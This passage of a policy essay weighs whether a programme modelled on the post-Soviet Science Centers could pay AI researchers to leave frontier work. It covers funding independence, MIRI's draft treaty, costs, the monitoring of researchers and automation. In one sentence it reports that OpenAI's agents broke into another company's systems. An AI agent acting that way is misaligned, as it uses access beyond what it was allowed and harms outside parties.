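OpenAI pays for its own fellowship, and Anthropic and OpenAI both contribute to the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. The simplest worry is that a company will avoid supporting its critics. There is no proof here that this has happened, and the two joint schemes have some protection because several competitors, philanthropies or public bodies share the cost. OpenAI's fellowship has less protection because the company provides both the stipend and the mentors. Fellows cannot use OpenAI's internal systems and normally have no authority over what it releases,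 so someone who left a company because its managers did not listen would have even less influence as a fellow.

The fellowship's timing also attracted suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced it hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The fellowship was probably not a response to the article, since a five-month programme takes more than a few hours to design. A more serious concern is that temporary outsiders cannot replace a permanent team with access to unreleased models.

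One of the main arguments the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made for its existence was that the field needed funders independent of the AI companies as these became more influential. The fund is now closing, and its successor has started with $1 million. Coefficient Giving is far larger. Its technical safety team made $140 million in grants in 2025, according to a comment on the forum post *A plea to the laid off from an ex-Googler*.

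Even independent foundations may come to rely on AI wealth. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects it to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is starting to depend on what frontier companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought Redwood in to investigate after OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems. The $40 billion is a projection and Redwood already has its grant, so most of this dependence has yet to develop.

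In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. Together with its founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares and a scheme that matches employees' donations, about 20 percent of the company would go to public purposes. AP's *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* reports that investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion, which would make the 5 percent worth nearly $50 billion, or about 40 times what the ISTC received up to 2017. Anthropic has mentioned uses including donations to non-profits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers affected by AI. AP found that the AI companies had not decided who would choose the recipients.

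If much of the money for researchers who leave AI companies came from AI shares, it would shrink when they needed it most. While valuations are high, researchers need less help because they have good offers and valuable shares of their own. A donor who owned $100 million of AI shares and gave away 5 percent of their value each year would give $5 million. If the price fell by 60 percent, the yearly gift would drop to $2 million, probably just as companies were dismissing staff whose own shares had lost most of their value. The Soviet weapons scientists did not have this problem, because their grants came from American and European budgets, which did not shrink when Russian institutes ran out of money. Donors can reduce the risk by selling some shares early and setting the proceeds aside.

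Shares can also affect what leavers feel free to say. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign very broad promises of silence or lose shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note that these promises would have barred them indefinitely from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. But former employees who still own shares lose money if their criticism lowers the price, even when no contract stops them from speaking. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He did still stand to gain from a higher valuation of OpenAI.

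## Would a programme modelled on the Science Centers work for AI researchers?

MIRI's draft treaty against superintelligence comes closest to applying the ISTC's model to AI. It cites the centre as a precedent, but its articles on research don't provide for a fund or salaries. Such a fund could work or fail depending mainly on whether companies still want the researchers. While they do, a donor has to compete with some of the richest employers in the world. If a treaty abolished the jobs, thousands of specialists would need new ones, and their position would be closer to that of Russian scientists in 1992.

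### What MIRI's draft takes from the ISTC

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor training above 10²². They would also restrict research, because they think a limit on computing would otherwise soon stop working. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it unmonitored.

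The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing it needs;
- ways to train models on scattered computers, outside monitored sites;
- better methods of manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international technical body would decide which of this research could continue under monitoring and which had to stop. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, would remain legal. *Article VIII*, a parallel text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict much more, including any improvement in the efficiency of frontier models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Under a wider ban, more people would lose their work and might need a grant.

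Article IX of the draft, on enforcement, would have each country set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish anyone who breaks the ban. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, while the researcher's own government watched for misconduct. Officials could also monitor these people's employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

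The commentary on Article IX cites the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring the employment of researchers in dangerous fields. It also presents the centre as evidence that incentives can complement penalties, particularly for experts who lose their jobs because of the treaty.

The ISTC is a weak precedent for monitoring. It knew what scientists did on the days it paid for, but its auditors had no right to ask about the scientists' other working days, and it did not track people who never applied. It therefore does not show that governments can keep track of a whole profession. The ISTC is a closer precedent for incentives, and MIRI's *Summary* describes it as a "peaceful alternative to weapons development". But Article IX requires penalties, not pay. To copy the ISTC, the treaty's members would also need a budget, rules on who qualifies, places for people to work and a supply of useful civilian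 projects.

### Other proposals to pay people to stop

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists moving people and money from riskier AI projects to other work as one way to slow dangerous AI. It does not estimate the cost, but people worried about AI have debated several schemes online. One would pay each of the world's 1,000 most respected AI researchers $1 million to spend three months on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Anyone who found a solution that specialists could not fault would receive another $100 million.

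The payments would come to $1 billion before any prize. Supporters did not expect a solution, but hoped that failure would convince the researchers that the problem was hard and perhaps change what they did afterwards. Critics replied that many would wrongly believe they had solved it, that some would take the money and retire, and that employers would resist losing staff for three months. One critic proposed starting with no more than five researchers, at $500,000 each plus a bonus. A trial of that size would cost little and would at least show whether anyone at a leading company would accept.

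Other suggestions include buying whole AI projects to close them, and paying researchers to sign contracts that bar them from similar work for a set time. Google DeepMind already uses such contracts to keep people from joining its rivals. Futurism's *Salad Days* reports one former employee's complaint that a year's wait is "forever in AI". Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, advised people never to sign. A donor who wanted researchers to stop for a year would have to compensate them for lost prospects as well as lost wages.

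### Which features of the Soviet case are missing?

The ISTC could attract scientists with about $21 a day because of conditions that do not exist in AI today, though a ban would create some of them.

| Soviet case after 1991 | AI while companies compete | AI under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Wages were tiny and late | Missing: pay is very high | Partly present: jobs disappear, but many people have savings |
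| Few lawful employers wanted the skills | Missing: several companies bid for them | Present for the banned research |
| The number of Soviet-trained specialists was roughly fixed | Missing: new people learn the skills every year | Present if the ban holds |
| Institutes still employed the scientists and could host grants | Missing: the employers want the original work to continue | Uncertain: companies could keep selling existing models |
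| Weapons work needed experienced people | Partly present: AI does some of the research | Depends on how capable AI is when the ban starts |

The first two rows matter most for a voluntary programme. A Russian physicist could keep his job at his institute and add a grant to his salary, whereas an AI researcher who accepted a grant to stop frontier work would normally have to resign.

Foreign researchers in the United States on the common H-1B work visa generally have 60 days to find a new sponsor when a job ends. A programme that took months to approve a grant, as the ISTC did, would lose many of them unless it could also employ them or arrange new visas.

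### What would it cost?

The cost depends on whether the programme aims at the few people who could lead the training of a frontier model, whom David Luan put at under 150, or at a wider group of about 10,000. The example below assumes, without survey data, that each of the 150 leaders would need $10 million a year and everyone else $1 million while companies compete, and that $300,000 a year would be enough for anyone under a ban.

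Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, according to *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026).

| Yearly cost of pay | 150 leaders | 10,000 people, including the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep competing | $1.5 billion | $11.4 billion |
| As a share of the four companies' 2025 AI spending | 0.4% | 3% |
| A treaty bans the work | $45 million | $3 billion |
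| As a share of the four companies' 2025 AI spending | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Computing would cost another $27 million a year for 150 people and $1.8 billion for 10,000, at the $15,000 a month reported for each of OpenAI's fellows.

The leading researchers could cost much more. Meta's reported offer of $250 million over four years is $62.5 million a year, and paying 150 people at that rate would cost about $9.4 billion a year. Even the lower estimate of $1.5 billion a year is more than the ISTC received in total from its founding to 2017.

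These sums are small beside the companies' spending, so the companies could easily outbid the programme. If a donor offered the 150 leaders $10 million each and their employers added $5 million each to keep them, the extra pay would cost the employers $750 million a year, or 0.2 percent of what the four companies spent in 2025. The donor also could not rely on employees having to wait years for their shares. Fortune reported that Google and Meta had given AI researchers large stock packages, which the researchers could convert to cash, sometimes within months.

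Sanders and Schneier want companies and other scientific institutions to stop offering such salaries. This would help a donor, but a company that cut its offers alone would probably lose people to its rivals. While companies keep bidding for researchers, a programme could realistically attract only people who already want to leave. It could attract them for much less than their former pay by offering colleagues, computing and a visa, but many of them would have left anyway.

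### Paying people after a ban

Governments could afford the programme under a ban on frontier AI research, but the difficulty would be deciding who needs the money. Most researchers would probably obey the law without a grant. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level once the research became illegal. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

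If 10,000 people did this work before the ban, the remaining effort would equal that of 100 to 1,000 full-time researchers. Paying all 10,000 would cost $3 million to $30 million a year for each full-time researcher's worth of illegal work that might otherwise continue, even if the grants stopped all of it. IPP had a similar problem on a smaller scale, since it paid many people without weapons skills to reach those who had them.

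The grants would also work better for some offenders than for others. Scher considers three kinds: secret state projects, established companies that generally obey the law, and academics or small groups who may have ideological reasons to continue. Pay could help the companies' former employees, who might otherwise go to work for an illegal employer when their savings ran out, but it would do little to stop people motivated by ideology. A scientist in a secret state project already has a salary, and his government would not let him apply, just as the Russian Ministry of Defence kept its biological institutes out of the ISTC.

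There are still good reasons to pay more people than the few who might break the law. Nobody would know in advance who those few were, and regular contact with a large group might bring early warning of an illegal project. Researchers might also resist a ban less if they expected help. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that employees have a reason to oppose a pause because it would destroy much of the value of their shares.

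Replies to *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggest that companies buy back shares from staff and pay them in money that would keep its value. The post itself recommends paid leave during a pause and an up-to-date plan for giving people new roles. Companies could take these steps before any treaty existed, which would reduce the number of people who needed public money. Employees who had already sold their shares would also have less reason to oppose a pause.

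The cost also depends on how long the ban lasts. Scher and colleagues think a halt might last for decades. Paying 10,000 people $300,000 a year each would cost $30 billion over ten years, but two years of pay would cost $6 billion and might be enough for most of them to find other careers. Researchers' knowledge would also become less useful after they stopped, as long as nobody else was secretly advancing the field.

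### Replacements and new entrants

A company that loses a researcher to a grant programme can promote or hire another. Suppose a donor pays 150 leaders a total of $1.5 billion a year to stop their work, and their employers make up for 80 percent of what is lost. The donor has then removed the equivalent of 30 leaders, at $50 million each per year. If the replacements are as good as the people who left, the donor gains only whatever those people do next.

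People disagree about how easily companies could replace leading researchers. Luan thinks such people are extremely scarce, so each departure would harm an employer. Sanders and Schneier believe that companies' hiring reflects a "myth of lone genius" (Berkman Klein Center, *How sky-high AI pay warps science*, 2026) and that science is more cooperative than this. If they are right, a team could manage without its star. Even if leaders are scarce, they might have successors within a few years, because newcomers rise quickly in this field.

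One proposed answer is a conditional pledge. Researchers would promise to stop improving AI for some months, but only if enough of their peers at all the leading companies made the same promise. This protects a researcher from giving up a job only to see a colleague take it. A donor would pay only if participants needed help with lost wages. But people could still lose their jobs or visas, and researchers in China might face worse penalties. If only Americans took part, the delay would be short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a complete American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

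Payments could also attract people into frontier research, since a student who knows that donors pay researchers to leave has one more reason to become a researcher. Larger grants would strengthen that incentive. For an engineer earning $1 million a year, a 10 percent chance of a $300,000 grant has an expected value of $30,000, or 3 percent of a year's pay, which would change few careers. A 10 percent chance of a $10 million grant would be worth $1 million, a full year's pay.

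Donors could limit eligibility to people who did the work before a fixed date. IPP formally required weapons experience from before 1991, although many participants did not have it. Under a ban on the relevant AI work, donors could probably keep the date fixed, because nobody could lawfully gain the qualifying experience afterwards. If companies were still hiring, donors who wanted to reach the current leading researchers would have to move the date every few years, and people would come to expect each change.

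### Does the new work stay harmless?

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, training models on human feedback makes them better at following instructions, which can make them safer but also makes them more useful products and so attracts money for the next generation. A donor who pays a capabilities researcher to work on safety may therefore also advance capabilities, much as a microbiologist's vaccine research can be useful for weapons. This is less of a risk when a warhead designer is paid to make artificial legs. If the grantee works at a frontier company, the grant may also free the company's own funds for capabilities research, much as critics feared that grants subsidised weapons institutes.

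The donor can reduce this danger by paying for work further from the frontier. The narrow uses that MIRI's draft permits, such as medical diagnosis, materials science and climate modelling, need people who can train models. This work is less likely to yield a better general-purpose system, but it can still do harm, since AI for drug discovery can have dual uses in biology. For safety projects, the donor could have specialists review plans and results before publication. Scher lists both kinds of review among his ways of enforcing a ban, but he admits that it is hard to predict what research will lead to. Reviews would slow the work and put off people who left a company because they wanted to publish.

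Paying researchers does not protect things that can be stolen without recruiting them, such as a model's weights. Scher doubts that companies' security would withstand attacks by a well-equipped state, and points out that secrets about training methods are often small pieces of knowledge. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk had full instructions for an anthrax weapon and still needed visiting experts, but a copied model is closer to a finished weapon than to instructions.

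Researchers would still be useful to a thief who wanted to improve the model or train its successor. Grants and computer security therefore protect against different risks, and a donor with limited money would have to compare them. If a model is already dangerous, securing its weights is probably the better thing to spend on first. Grants are more useful when the danger lies in the next model and few people know how to build it.

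### Monitoring and civil liberties

The ISTC paid scientists in return for timesheets, and they could decline the arrangement. Several AI proposals would subject people to monitoring whether or not they agreed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers and monitoring their computers. Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* provides for monitoring researchers' "employment status and whereabouts", whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues mentions only employment status. Scher's later list of 28 measures includes lie detectors, sting operations and bans on personal devices at work.

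A government could easily use such powers for other purposes. If it knows where its AI researchers live, work and travel, it could use that information against critics. China already restricts travel by some AI researchers. In the United States, a ban on publishing research might also violate the right to free speech. The Supreme Court has never clearly tested the American rule that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment someone creates it. In 1979, the government dropped a case against a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works.

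Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their plan, but reply that continuing the race is more dangerous to liberty. They expect that a private company would otherwise build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow powers, public reporting and shared control by several countries as safeguards. This reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly likely to arrive soon. It also does not show that tracking individuals is necessary, because the same treaty would monitor chips, and Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects.

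A voluntary programme would be much less intrusive. Grantees could report their work every quarter and agree to interviews, as ISTC scientists did. Researchers with the most to hide would not apply, so governments would still need other ways to find them. Consent would also mean less under a ban, because a researcher might have no other income in the field and could not easily refuse the conditions.

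### If AI does the research

Frontier AI companies are trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, a problem the Science Centers' donors did not face with the weapons designers they paid. Scher says that people remain important for now, but he expects this to change substantially within several years. He thinks AI will probably do a large share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. If he is right, a programme that removes people from frontier research will remove a shrinking share of the work, and companies will find it easier to replace those who leave.

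A shortage of computing could slow this shift. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so even tireless AI researchers would have to wait for enough chips to test their ideas at scale. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far computing limits frontier research, and that earlier studies disagree.

While people still direct AI research, automation may make a few researchers more important. A researcher with good judgement who directs hundreds of AI agents can do more than one who directs a small team, so persuading that person to stop would have a larger effect. Employers would know this and offer such researchers more to stay. The researchers whom AI replaced would be cheaper to recruit for safety work and might do it well, but paying them would not slow frontier AI development, because their employers would no longer need them.

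Automation would weaken the case for grants under a ban as well. Scher points out that secret AI research now needs both experts and computing, but computing alone would be enough once AI could do the experts' part. AI systems are also easier to copy and harder to detect than people, although monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections. He cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. If a government began paying researchers only after AI could replace them, it might keep them all in civilian work and still miss a secret project running on a few machines.
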